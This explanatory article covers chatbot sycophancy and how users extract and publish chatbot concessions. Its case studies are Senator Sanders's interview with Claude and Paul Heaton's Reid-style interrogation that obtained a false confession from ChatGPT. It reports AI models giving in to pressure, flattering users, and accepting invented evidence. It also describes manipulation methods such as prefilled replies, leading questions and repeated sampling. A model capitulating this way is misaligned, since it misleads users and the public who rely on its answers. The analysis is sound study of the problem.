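# Chatbot agreement obtained under pressure and presented as endorsement

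## How a chatbot's agreement is obtained and turned into a quotation

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, and Grok, which answers users on the social network X. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives.

When a user disputes a chatbot's answer, the chatbot often changes it. Some users then publish the new answer as proof that "the AI" supports them or has confessed to something. Politicians, journalists, advertisers, campaigners in disputes about science, and people suing chatbot companies have all done this. How much the agreement is worth as evidence depends heavily on how the user got it, which the published version rarely shows.

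*Pushback* is a user's message saying or implying that the chatbot's last answer is wrong, with or without reasons. A *concession* is a chatbot's statement that it now accepts what the user has been urging, whether or not that is true. A *capitulation* is a concession made when the user has supplied no new evidence or argument that would justify it. A *correction* is a change from a wrong answer to a right one after pushback. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear at the expense of accuracy. A *published concession* is a concession that somebody shows to other people, as a screenshot, clip, quotation or court exhibit, to support a claim.

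A reader who sees only the chatbot's last message can't tell whether it was correcting a mistake or giving in to pressure, because both kinds of reply tend to open with "You're right" and an apology.

### Why replies follow the user

Each time a user writes, the software gives the language model the whole conversation so far, and the model produces its next reply from that text. It does not hold a position between messages. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Using the Messages API*, developers send the full history with every request by default. They can write Claude's earlier replies themselves, so a program can show Claude a conversation in which "Claude" has already agreed and ask for the next line. Someone typing into the Claude app can't do this. With Claude 4.5 and earlier models, a developer could also write the first words of the reply and let the model finish the sentence.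 Later models reject such requests.

The user's insistence is part of the input the model uses to generate its answer. By the third "no, you're wrong", that input contains three objections and probably a couple of partial concessions by the chatbot, and the next reply has to continue from all of it.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a single sentence placed before a multiple-choice question moved a model's probabilities. Of the sentences tested, "I insist the answer is B" had the largest effect. A sentence that mentioned B as one of the listed options, but asserted nothing, had between a third and three quarters of that effect. Most of the models were small by current standards, so the exact fractions may not carry over to the big commercial chatbots.

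The input also contains text that the user normally doesn't see, mainly the *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the company running the chatbot places before the conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's apps use one at the start of every conversation to supply current information and to encourage certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually.

Training adds a pull of its own. After a model has learned from text, companies commonly refine it with human ratings: people compare two replies and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their picks as a score, and further training shifts the chatbot towards high-scoring replies. If raters pick agreeable replies somewhat more often than they should, agreement earns points. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the consequences (RLHF is reinforcement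 learning from human feedback, the usual name for this procedure). In the idealised case, training turns the starting model's probability of giving reply $y$ to conversation $x$ into

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $r$ is the learned score and $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model endorses a user's false claim 30% of the time, that endorsing replies score one point higher than correcting ones, and that $\beta$ is 1. After training it endorses the claim 54% of the time. Had it started at 1%, the same push would have taken it to just under 3%. So the effect is strongest where the model was unsure to begin with, which presumably includes a lot of contested political and moral questions.

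Raters favour agreement less than this account suggests, according to Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They measured how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable of the two in three collections of human comparisons. In the collection with the largest gap, the preferred reply was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, with the rest ties. In the one with the smallest gap, the two figures were nearly equal. Much of the preference for agreement also occurred where agreement was appropriate, for instance because the user had a fact right. However, when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more validating reply by 23 percentage points.

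The habit can start before a model is trained on human ratings. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models, taken from successive stages of training. The versions fresh from text training mostly kept a right answer when the user objected without giving a reason. Every later version gave up right answers more often, including those that had been trained to imitate example conversations but not yet trained on preferences. In one model family, preference training then reduced the tendency. Human ratings look like one contributor among several, and the way a model is trained matters a lot.

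### From conversation to artifact

Turning a chatbot conversation into a quotation that people can share takes four steps: choosing the question, pressing or instructing the chatbot, selecting a passage, and circulating it. In an invented example that shows all four, a campaigner wants the town council to close the high street to cars.

The campaigner asks, "Isn't it true that closing the high street to cars would help local shops?" rather than asking what happens to shops when towns do this. This wording shows which answer the user hopes for. Shapira and colleagues point out that the framing of a question can convey a user's stance without any explicit statement, and that the stance can build up over several turns. The chatbot's first reply is still balanced. It says that visitor numbers often go up, shops that rely on drivers can lose trade, and results differ between towns.

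Most people who question a chatbot in public are not seeking its agreement for use in a campaign. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of how people call on Grok in conversations on X, found that 54.4% of prompts sought context or tried to verify something. Another 12.5% were debate prompts, in which users challenged a view or looked for supporting arguments. Some of these debate prompts probably came from people collecting material to use against opponents.

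The campaigner then accuses the chatbot of dodging, reminds it that it has just admitted visitor numbers go up, and demands a yes or a no. The chatbot replies, "You're right, I was hedging. Yes, closing the high street would help local shops." This is a capitulation, because the campaigner only repeated half of the chatbot's own answer and added nothing new.

The demand for a yes or no probably influenced the answer here more than the accusation did. A balanced answer does not fit into one word, so the instruction rules out the accurate reply. The programmer Simon Willison calls this common trick a "popular screenshot attack", and reports that Claude's system prompt now contains a passage guarding against it when the issue is complex or contested.

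Documented cases differ greatly in how the agreement was obtained. In some, a user pushes back for many rounds. In others, the user only asks a leading question or tells the chatbot to write a particular statement. The output may then not be a concession, because the chatbot never expressed the opposite view in that conversation. A chatbot that writes an apology on request has followed an instruction, so the apology can't prove the same things as a concession won by argument, even if the two texts match word for word.

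The campaigner then crops the image so that only "Yes, closing the high street would help local shops" remains. The crop removes the sentence before it, because "I was hedging" would show an alert reader that something came earlier. The campaigner posts the image with the caption "Even the AI agrees". A neighbour shares it, and at the next council meeting somebody refers to "an AI analysis". The chatbot did write every word in the image, but the image leaves out its balanced answer, which was its only reply to a question it could answer freely.

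### What a screenshot leaves out

Screenshots suit this purpose well, and the reasons people give for using them are mostly innocent. *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (Zaki, Nelson and Weigle, 2026) lists several: moving a post from one platform to another, keeping evidence in case the author deletes it, combining several posts, adding comments or highlights, joking, and criticising a post without sending its author any traffic. In each case, the person who takes the screenshot gains control over the record from the original author. A chatbot conversation often has no public original because it sits in the user's private account. Unless the user publishes a link to the whole conversation, outsiders have only the image.

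Viewers seem to accept such images as proof partly because of what surrounds the text. *Screenshot News Within Italian Fringe Telegram Channels* (Zurovac, 2025) examines 200 items from seven channels that spread anti-vaccine, pro-Russian and similar content. Status bars, platform icons and other parts of the interface made the images look authentic. The channels cropped news stories to the headline, picture and first paragraph, and gave no link. They rarely captured openly conspiratorial websites, preferring mainstream newspapers and officials, whose words count for more when they appear to support the other side. In Zurovac's account, the channels persuade by selecting a fragment and giving it a new frame, and the missing context helps because followers fill the gap with a story they already share.

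*The legitimation of screenshots as visual evidence in social media* (Inwood and Zappavigna, 2024) studied misleading YouTube videos about the Notre-Dame fire and an internet hoax, and found that screenshots and voiceover worked together to create "technological authority". It did not look at chatbots, but a picture of a chatbot's reply has the same features (the logo, the familiar typeface, the box for the next message), and people usually share it for the authority of the technology. Forgeries aside, the interface is decent evidence that a chatbot produced the sentence, but it doesn't show how the sentence came about.

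A screenshot of a concession usually omits the earlier turns, the system prompt, any stored memory about the user, the exact model version, and the failed attempts. The high-street example shows the effect that omitting the earlier turns can have. Even the user who took the screenshot may not know the system prompt. Anthropic publishes one version for each current model, but it applies only to some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions.

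Stored memory is easier to overlook. Many chatbots keep notes on a user from past conversations and add them to the input of new ones. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, then generated personal advice with and without a profile drawn from each person's history. The profile raised the measure of excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, so the effect is not inherent to the technology. In newer work on 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of about 7 percentage points. Even when an honest user posts a complete screenshot of a new chat, the answer may therefore reflect weeks of that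 user's opinions that the screenshot doesn't show.

Even when a screenshot shows the model's name, the name does not fully identify what produced the answer, because companies revise a model's hidden instructions (its system prompt) without renaming it. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that Claude Haiku 4.5 has one system prompt from October 2025 and another from January 2026. *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, from NewsGuard, a company that audits chatbots for false claims, lists more things that can change an answer, including the user's subscription tier, location and language. So getting a different reply to the same question a month later does not show that the screenshot is fake.

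A person can also get a particular sentence from a chatbot by asking repeatedly and leaving out the failed attempts. *An AI Odyssey, Part 2*, a post on the mathematician John D. Cook's blog, stresses that language models do not guarantee the same output twice, even from identical input. If a chatbot produces the sentence in one conversation out of ten, a person who starts twenty separate conversations has an 88% chance of getting it at least once, and can post only that conversation. This requires no pressure, and no single conversation would look suspicious even in full.

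An X user told readers in a Community Note (a correction that users can attach to a post) that "Screenshots of ChatGPT responses don't prove AI independence", since users can steer the answers with their prompts. The note is preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2025).

### What the concession is supposed to show

People offer published concessions as three different things, and the weak point is different in each.

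The chatbot may concede an opinion, such as that the council *should* close the high street. No record can confirm or refute this, so the concession can add weight only if the chatbot is a competent and impartial judge and would have given the same verdict to a user who wanted the opposite. An opponent of the closure can easily test the second condition by asking the opposite question just as forcefully and comparing the answers.

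Another kind of claim is a report of fact, such as that visitor numbers in a neighbouring town rose by a fifth after cars were removed. There should be an outside record of this. If the town's figures confirm the claim, the campaigner can cite them and doesn't need the chatbot. If nobody can find the figures, the chatbot's acceptance of the number after some pushing is a poor substitute.

The last is an admission about the chatbot or its maker, for example that the company trained it to play down the benefits of car-free streets. This is a *self-report*, a chatbot's statement about its own workings, history, motives or maker. It sounds like the strongest of these statements because listeners tend to believe people who admit something against their own interest. But the model's input normally contains no record of how the company trained it. The input may contain the system prompt, so a chatbot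 can sometimes report its current instructions correctly. For anything earlier, the model has to rely on what its training text contained about chatbots in general and on what the user has suggested. Ratings may not help much here either. For contested claims about the nature of AI, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters in two of their three collections preferred the more validating reply, by 11 and 12 percentage points.

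A single quotation can also serve more than one use. The campaigner can get the chatbot to say that it had been "holding back" the truth about car-free streets and caption this as an admission, while readers take it as confirmation that the shops would do better.

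## Senator Sanders's interview with Claude

On 19 March 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent US senator from Vermont, posted a nine-minute YouTube video in which he questioned Claude about AI and privacy. Claude made factual statements about data collection, came close to an admission about AI companies, and gave an opinion on a policy that Sanders was already promoting. Sanders pushed back only once, on the opinion. Otherwise he asked questions, some of them leading, and Claude gave the kind of answers they suggested.

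The video looks like a small congressional hearing. Sanders sits at a long boardroom table, facing a smartphone on a microphone stand. Aiello (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Had a Long Conversation With AI. Reddit Didn't Hold Back*, describes a dark room, slightly sinister music and a voice like a young woman's, and reports about 2.6 million views within five days. In his caption, reproduced in Vox Populi's blog post *Senator Bernie Sanders* (2026), Sanders called what the "AI agent" said about the dangers of AI "shocking" and wrote that it "should wake us up".

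### The questions and the reversal

Sanders begins by giving his name and office, so Claude's input contains both from the first message. He asks how much companies use the information that AI collects, and what would surprise Americans about how it is collected. Claude replies that companies gather people's browsing history, location, purchases and searches, and even record how long someone pauses on a page, then feed this data into AI systems that build detailed profiles. When Sanders asks what the goal is, Claude answers, "Money, Senator." IBTimes UK reports that, when discussing democracy, Claude describes campaigns that find voters with particular vulnerabilities, such as financial anxiety or social isolation, and send them messages designed to exploit those vulnerabilities.

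In his most leading question, recounted in The Mary Sue's *‘You really can’t’*, Sanders asks how people can trust AI companies to protect their privacy when those companies use personal information to make money. Claude repeats the premise in stronger terms and concludes, "How do you trust that? You really can't." Claude had not argued the other side, so its answer is not a concession.

Sanders then turns to a moratorium on new data centres. According to *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI* (Marx, 2026), he had become the first member of Congress to demand one in December 2025. Mike Masnick quotes Claude's first answer in Techdirt's *Bernie Sanders “Interviewed” A Chatbot To Expose AI’s Secrets*. Claude calls it a tough question with real trade-offs. It says a moratorium would buy time to put protections in place, but a targeted approach "might be stronger". That approach would require explicit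 consent, limit what data companies can train on, and give people the right to see and delete their information, while allowing development to continue.

About seven and a half minutes into the interview, according to the automatic transcript in PolitiQuote's *Bernie Sanders*, Sanders objects that AI companies are putting hundreds of millions of dollars into politics to stop these safeguards. He says Claude "may be right" that the safeguards would be the better approach, but "it ain't going to happen soon". He then asks whether, "given that reality", Claude thinks "it makes sense to have a moratorium" to slow the process down.

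Claude answers, "You're absolutely right, Senator. I was being naive about the political reality." It says that waiting for the right safeguards only gives companies time to entrench their power and collect more data, so a moratorium is "a pragmatic response". Claude adds that a moratorium would give lawmakers leverage to demand real protections before companies could keep expanding. Six days later, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a national moratorium.

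### How people received it

Many supporters took Claude's answers as confirmation. "Bernie is right. Claude is right," one reader commented on Vox Populi. Another was encouraged by Claude's reversal, provided nobody had manipulated it, and urged legislators to act on what the two "have agreed on". The Mary Sue called the talk honest and unsettling. Its account of the moratorium exchange gives Sanders's argument and Claude's agreement but omits Claude's first answer, as a cropped screenshot might. To Sanders's credit, the video includes that answer, so anyone who watches to the end can see that Claude changed its position and what Sanders said just before.

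The critics came from both left and right. In RedState's *'Old Man Yells at Claude'*, a conservative columnist complained that Sanders was treating generated text as "something closer to sworn testimony". Marx, writing in the left-wing magazine The Nation, considers a moratorium essential but faulted the interview because Claude's answers confirmed the direction of the questions. According to Aiello, one Reddit user described the video as "the standard game of beating an AI into submission". That description poorly fits Sanders's single, fairly courteous objection. Another Reddit user, who generally disagreed with Sanders about the moratorium, wrote "That isn't his fault", pointing out that the senator had pushed back and Claude had simply accepted it.

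Other viewers cared more about whether the privacy claims were true, and mostly thought they were. The security expert Bruce Schneier's only comment of his own in *Sen. Sanders Talks to Claude About AI and Privacy* (2026) was that "Claude is actually pretty good on the issues". Aiello found none of the points new, and listed earlier reporting on the same practices, including Instacart's pricing experiments and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which Facebook let outside apps take the data of about 87 million users. Even the RedState column grants that data collection raises real concerns, but adds that Claude repeating them doesn't make them any truer.

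Masnick also complains that Claude's answer was inaccurate. The tracking it describes is the business of data brokers, advertising firms and some social media companies, whereas Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and from developers who pay to use its models. He thinks that AI companies do raise privacy problems, especially through the profiles they can build from conversations, but that rules that lump all these businesses together would fix nothing. One of his readers replied that a privacy law covering everybody would not need the distinction. That may be true, but "You really can't" was an answer about AI companies, and Claude supported it by describing firms whose whole business depends on extracting value from personal data, a description that fits Anthropic poorly.

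Gizmodo found the privacy points sound but unoriginal, and saw some value in getting Claude "on record". It expected Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would one day have to answer in Congress for what the company's model had said. Amodei could fairly reply that Claude was summarising public writing about data collection for a senator known for attacking corporate power.

It is unclear how much the senator's name shaped the answers. Gizmodo reported that Claude plays down data collection if a user claims to be Donald Trump. Its evidence was a post on X by Will Manidis, the founder of an AI company, who compared an answer for Sanders with one for "the President". Gizmodo did not report a test of its own. A single pair of answers could differ by chance, but the claim is consistent with the experiments in which putting a user profile before the question made models more agreeable.

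### Masnick's counter-interview

Masnick responded to the video by interviewing Claude himself. He first told Claude that he was writing an article about the Sanders video and wanted the conversation to show how silly such interviews are. Then he asked whether Sanders's questions had influenced the alarming answers. "Almost certainly, yes," Claude replied, explaining that frightening questions lead to alarming answers. When Sanders asked about trust, Claude had said "You really can't", but it defended Anthropic to Masnick, saying that the company publishes its privacy practices, is subject to existing law, and doesn't depend on selling personal data. Claude described the moratorium exchange as "an AI being socially pressured into validating a predetermined conclusion".

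In one question, Masnick mistakenly said that Sanders had told Claude it was "being naive" before it agreed to the moratorium. In the exchange as Masnick quotes it, Claude applies the word to itself and Sanders never uses it. Claude did not correct Masnick, and went on to summarise Sanders's objection as "wrong answer, try again", which leaves out the argument about lobbying. This is a small example of a chatbot going along with its questioner, which the counter-interview was meant to expose, and Masnick doesn't appear to have noticed it.

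Masnick calls both interviews "equally meaningless as policy evidence", because each gave the questioner answers that fitted the questioner's framing. This judgement about policy is hard to fault, since two contrary answers produced this way can't help someone decide whether to trust AI companies with personal data. He goes further when he warns readers not to treat chatbot output "as evidence of anything". But the two interviews are some evidence about Claude, and he uses them that way in his article. The evidence is rough, because he changed the questions, the stated purpose and the questioner all at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered most.

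### A reason or insistence

Before Claude reversed its position, Sanders gave a reason and asked whether a moratorium makes sense if the safeguards are politically blocked. Masnick writes that Claude reversed "because a human told it to", which would make this a plain capitulation, but that explanation leaves out Sanders's reason and the condition in his question.

On the favourable reading, Claude was right to change its answer. It had first ranked targeted rules above a moratorium. Sanders argued that targeted rules were unavailable, without disputing the ranking. That left a choice between a moratorium and carrying on as before, and Claude had already said that a moratorium would buy time. It could therefore choose a moratorium while still preferring targeted rules.

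The premise about lobbying also had some support. IBTimes UK reports that in August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced $100 million for a political committee opposed to strict AI regulation, and that Meta set aside tens of millions for another. The prediction that safeguards would not come soon has been correct so far, at least by Sanders's account. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that in December 2026 he was still protesting that Congress allowed companies to release AI "without even the most basic safeguards".

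The unfavourable reading starts from a gap in the argument. If the industry can buy enough influence to stop a consent rule, it can presumably also stop a ban on building data centres, which would cost it more. When the moratorium bill appeared, Mollenkamp, in *Data center moratorium pitched as counter to AI impacts*, judged it unlikely to advance while Republicans controlled Congress. If the industry can block both measures, its influence is no reason to prefer the ban. Claude doesn't mention this in its reply, as the press quoted it.

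Claude could have argued that towns and states can refuse data centres without waiting for Congress. More than 100 communities had already done so, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from the senator's office. The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers* reports that by August New York had passed a moratorium and fourteen other states had considered restrictions. But states can also pass privacy rules, as California did years ago, so the local route doesn't obviously favour a moratorium. There may be a good case for Claude's new position, but Claude didn't make it. It spoke instead of leverage for "lawmakers like yourself", meaning members of Congress.

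Being reminded of a fact is a good reason to reconsider, because people often know something but don't apply it to a question until somebody points out that it is relevant. This weakens the objection that the lobbying was not new to Claude, which Sanders himself assumed when he said "as I'm sure you're aware".

The size of the shift in Claude's answer is more telling. Sanders asked what followed *if* the safeguards were blocked. Claude could have said that this would strengthen the case for a moratorium, but that a moratorium would face the same opponents and would not stop existing data centres from collecting data. Instead, Claude accepted the premise outright, told Sanders he was "absolutely right" and called its own earlier answer naive, although Sanders had just allowed that the answer might be correct. Claude no longer mentioned the trade-offs that had made the question "really tough"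 a minute earlier.

Sanders's argument justified part of Claude's shift. Moving towards a moratorium was reasonable on the assumption he asked Claude to make. But Claude's unconditional endorsement and self-reproach were a capitulation, because nothing he had shown justified them.

This is a judgement about whether the words were justified, and it leaves open what produced them. A model that weighed the lobbying argument could have written this reply, and so could a model that agrees with any senator who objects. To tell them apart, somebody would have to rerun the conversation up to Claude's first answer and then vary the next message:

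- Sanders's own objection about lobbying, word for word.
- The same tone with no reason: "Claude, the problem with what you said is that it's wrong. Do you think it makes sense to have a moratorium?"
- A reason that pushes the other way: "The problem with what you said is that strict rules will just send the industry abroad. Given that reality, doesn't it make sense to leave the companies alone?"

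If the bare objection worked as well as the lobbying argument, the argument itself had no effect. The response to the opposite pushback is harder to interpret, because both reasons deserve some weight and a sensible adviser might shift a little in each direction. But it would be damning if Claude told one senator that he was absolutely right to want a moratorium and another that he was absolutely right to want no rules at all. Clark Gaylord, a commenter on Schneier's blog, tried something similar by impersonating the late conservative writer William F. Buckley, and called the results "illuminating" without saying what they were.

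Each version would need to be run many times. Suppose, hypothetically, that Claude endorsed the moratorium in 18 of 20 runs after the lobbying argument and in 17 of 20 after the bare objection. The senator's reason, however good, would then have made little difference. If the second figure were 3 of 20, the favourable reading would be much more plausible. Some runs should also have the user give no name, and others should have the user claim to be a senator of the other party. Researchers have measured the effects of pushback this way across many models and questions, but not for this conversation.

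A faithful rerun also depends on information from Sanders's team. Reddit users quoted by Aiello wondered whether Sanders's staff had given Claude instructions or background before filming, and some objected that he had used Sonnet, a cheaper model than Anthropic's Opus. Masnick writes in Techdirt that the video shows no sign of earlier prompting, but it doesn't rule it out. Sanders's team could settle this by releasing the full conversation, the exact model used, any instructions or stored memory, and a note of any cuts.

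## A false confession obtained from ChatGPT by police interrogation methods

Sanders presumably believed what he got Claude to agree to, but Paul Heaton set out to make a chatbot agree to something he knew was false. Heaton is the academic director of the Quattrone Center for the Fair Administration of Justice at the University of Pennsylvania's law school. He spent a weekend accusing ChatGPT of hacking into his email and sending text messages to his contacts, which it hadn't done and couldn't do. He eventually got it to accept a written statement about the messages by pressing it repeatedly, lying about the evidence, and offering it wording.

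Heaton wanted to see whether methods that produce false confessions from people would also work on ChatGPT. He presents its agreement as evidence about interrogation and doesn't claim that the accusation was true. The main account is an April 2026 article in The Intercept by the journalist Radley Balko, who discloses a journalism fellowship at Heaton's centre. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment from The Intercept, which is suing the company over its use of articles to train ChatGPT.

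### From denial to a signed statement

Heaton opened with the accusation, and ChatGPT denied it. He then tried bargaining, telling it that things would go "a lot better for you" if it admitted what it had done. In Lowering the Bar's *ChatGPT Confesses to a Crime It Didn’t Commit*, a post on a legal humour blog, the blogger wonders what he was threatening it with. ChatGPT kept replying, correctly, that it could not have got into his email. Knox (2026), in *A Chatbot’s False Confession*, quotes another refusal from this stage: "I won't produce a false confession". (She describes the target as Heaton's text-messaging app, not his email.)

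Heaton then looked up the name of a real OpenAI employee and falsely told ChatGPT that this person had contacted him about "an architectural flaw in the code" that had let it into his email. ChatGPT had until then flatly denied the accusation. By Heaton's account, it now replied that the accusation was impossible but that it couldn't prove his claims wrong. Heaton says he could tell it was "struggling". The blogger at Lowering the Bar objects that a chatbot has no feelings to struggle with, which is a fair complaint about the word, but the replies had changed either way.

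*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) offers a plausible explanation. Companies train chatbots to go along with what users want, so a model may accept a user's claim because it can't refute it. Philosophers call this an argument from ignorance. Heaton's lie was well suited to it because a chatbot can't refute a report of what an OpenAI employee said in private.

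Finally, Heaton asked, "OK, here's a confession. Will you sign it?" He gave ChatGPT his version of events and says he "eventually came up with wording" that it could endorse, which suggests it rejected at least one draft. The Intercept prints only the final text. Any rejected drafts would be more informative, because they would show what ChatGPT still would not endorse after the lie.

### What ChatGPT accepted

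The statement has two sentences. The first describes an OpenAI investigation, which supposedly concluded that an architectural flaw had caused "an OpenAI system associated with this ChatGPT session" to send unauthorised texts that seemed to come from Heaton. The second begins "I accept this conclusion" and offers to help the technical team answer questions and prevent a recurrence.

Very little of the original accusation remains in the statement. Heaton had accused ChatGPT of hacking his email, but the statement mentions neither hacking nor email. The culprit is a "system associated with" the session, which could be almost any piece of OpenAI's software. Blaming a flaw also removes any suggestion that somebody did it on purpose. The offer to answer questions covers only what ChatGPT did "in this chat", where Heaton was interrogating it.

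ChatGPT takes a position on what happened only in the words "I accept this conclusion", and "accept" is ambiguous. It can mean believing a finding or just not contesting it, as an employee might accept the result of a disciplinary hearing. The phrase about preventing a recurrence does imply that something occurred, but neither phrase adds any information about the event.

This is still a concession, and probably a capitulation. Heaton's new claim would have been a good reason to change the answer if it had been true, since a company's finding about its own software should outweigh a chatbot's general knowledge of what it can do. But ChatGPT had only the word of a user who had been demanding a confession all weekend. It could have replied that *if* OpenAI had found such a flaw, it could not confirm or dispute the finding. The statement omits the "if". It also makes the evidence sound stronger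 than what Heaton says he supplied, turning a lie about one employee's message into the conclusion of an investigation.

The retellings then put back what the statement left out. In The Intercept's summary, ChatGPT agreed that an investigation had shown "it hacked Heaton's accounts", which restores the hacking and makes ChatGPT the hacker. The headline at Lowering the Bar, "ChatGPT Confesses", omits the investigation as well. The blogger defends this reading by arguing that "I robbed the bank due to an architectural flaw" would count as a confession. It would, but the speaker in that example admits to the robbery, while ChatGPT's statement refers to a system associated with a session. A closer parallel is a bank clerk who signs a paper accepting the bank's finding that a computer linked to the clerk's desk moved the money. A prosecutor would certainly use the paper, and American courts can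 treat a statement that somebody adopts as that person's own, but it would not show that the clerk knew anything about the transfer.

*Why would ChatGPT "confess" to a crime it didn't commit?*, Balko's version of the article for his own newsletter, at least puts the verb in quotation marks. Landes's *ChatGPT Just Confessed to Murder It Couldn't Commit* is the most distorted version, turning the statement about text messages into "a detailed murder confession" to a killing decades old. Landes names neither Heaton nor the victim and quotes none of the confession. The Intercept's article explains that Heaton chose hacking as the crime because he couldn't accuse software of murder.

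### How police get innocent people to confess

Heaton borrowed his tactics from the Reid technique, the most influential interrogation method in American police training. John E. Reid developed it in the 1940s with Fred Inbau. According to *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, the technique begins with an interview meant to reveal whether the suspect is lying, using cues such as slouching or looking away. Studies have found that these cues don't work. If the investigator decides that the suspect is lying, a nine-step interrogation follows. The investigator states that the suspect is guilty, rejects denials and presents evidence, which may be invented. The investigator may also sympathise and suggest excuses, then offer a choice between a shameful version of the crime and a forgivable one, without the option of innocence. Once the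 suspect admits something, the investigator develops the admission into a full account.

Reid made his name by getting Darrel Parker to confess to raping and murdering his wife. Parker was innocent and eventually won a $500,000 settlement.

Reid's firm denies that the technique is to blame for false confessions. In *Research Scientist Gets It Wrong*, Buckley (2024) attributes them to conduct that courts already condemn, such as threats, promises of leniency and excessively long questioning. By that standard, Heaton misused the method when he promised that things would go better if ChatGPT confessed. But that promise failed, and ChatGPT shifted after Heaton lied about evidence, a tactic the US Supreme Court has allowed police to use since *Frazier v. Cupp* in 1969.

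Saul Kassin, a psychologist at John Jay College in New York and the review's lead author, distinguishes two kinds of false confession that police induce. In a *compliant* confession, suspects know they are innocent but confess to end the interrogation or to gain something, such as being allowed to sleep or go home. In an *internalised* confession, suspects come to believe that they may have done it. Peter Reilly, who was innocent, was 18 when he found his mother's body in 1973. After police questioned him for hours and claimed he had failed an infallible lie detector test, he said, "Well, it really looks like I did it." He later described a vivid memory of cutting her throat. Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman also identified a voluntary kind, in which people confess to police without any pressure. About 200 people did so after the kidnapping of Charles Lindbergh's baby in 1932.

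False evidence can produce both compliant and internalised confessions. Kassin and a colleague tested its effect in 1996 by falsely accusing students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key. When the experimenters only asked for a signed confession, 48% signed. When an accomplice also said she had seen the student hit the key, 94% signed, and a fair number of them came to believe they had done it. These students risked little by signing, and *False Confessions*, a review hosted on the website of Reid's firm, objects that staged exercises with students and volunteers lack the pressures of a serious criminal investigation. That is a fair reason for caution about the percentages, but real cases show the same effect. Marty Tankleff, aged 17, confessed to attacking his parents after a detective falsely told him that his father had woken from a coma and accused him.

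Investigators also supply details of the crime. Garrett (2010), in *Substance of False Confessions*, found that all but two of the exonerated people in the study had given surprisingly detailed and accurate accounts of crimes they knew nothing about, most likely because police had disclosed the details during questioning. In a later count cited by Kassin and colleagues, 62 of 66 such confessions contained accurate facts that were not public. Police often disclose details by accident, through leading questions or by showing the suspect photographs of the scene. The details then look like proof that the suspect was there. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey calls statements that authorities obtain by such means "extracted testimony".

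### How far the comparison goes

The closest match to a police interrogation is the use of supplied details. ChatGPT's statement attributes the texts to an architectural flaw that Heaton had invented and told ChatGPT about. A reader who didn't know this might take the statement for inside knowledge of OpenAI's systems. Anyone who reads a chatbot's admission about its maker, including the Gemini admissions that Robby Starbuck cites in his defamation suit against Google, needs to know whether the user mentioned the details first. This is easy to check if the user releases the conversation, because every word is on record. Kassin and colleagues recommend filming police interrogations from start to finish for much the same reason.

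The flaw was also the kind of excuse that Reid's followers offer suspects, because it let ChatGPT admit that something had happened without admitting that it had meant any harm. Heaton's lie therefore combined false evidence with a forgivable version of the crime, though he may not have intended this and nobody knows whether it mattered.

The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, a standard psychological test, separately measures how far people *yield* to leading questions and how far they *shift* their answers after being told they have done badly. This distinction also applies well to chatbots. Sanders's question about trusting AI companies invited yielding. A user who only repeats "you're wrong" is trying to get the chatbot to shift. When Heaton pressured ChatGPT without evidence, it neither yielded nor shifted, at least in this conversation.

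The comparison is much weaker on why the suspect gives in. Knox describes 53 hours of questioning over five days by Italian police, who kept her awake late into the night without food or a lawyer. The compliant type fits ChatGPT badly, because ChatGPT doesn't get tired, faced no prison sentence and had no reason to want the questioning to end. The internalised type doesn't fit well either. Reilly came to distrust his own memory, but ChatGPT had no memory of the supposed event to distrust, and its denials came from general knowledge of what ChatGPT can do. Two people in a Nebraska case still had vivid "memories" of a murder when DNA evidence cleared them 20 years later, whereas a new chat with ChatGPT would start without Heaton's story unless a stored memory carried it over.

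Kassin uses these differences to make the result sound more alarming. He told The Intercept that ChatGPT lacks the stress and fatigue that make people vulnerable, and asked, "If ChatGPT can be induced into a false confession, then who isn't vulnerable?" But ChatGPT is easier to mislead than a person in other respects. An innocent person usually remembers being somewhere else and has a strong interest in holding on to that memory. ChatGPT had no such memory or interest, and it generates each reply from a conversation that the interrogator largely controls. The Intercept's article calls it "hyper-rational", but a rational suspect would have asked for proof that the OpenAI employee had said anything. Research on people has already firmly established the danger of lying to suspects, and Heaton's result adds little to it.

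### One conversation without a control

Heaton doesn't appear to have published a transcript or a fuller account, and nobody seems to have repeated the exercise systematically. The Intercept doesn't identify the version of ChatGPT or mention how many attempts he made. One success proves that a false confession was possible, but not how often it would happen. It also can't show which tactic mattered, because the draft statement followed a lie, which itself followed a lot of accusation and bargaining.

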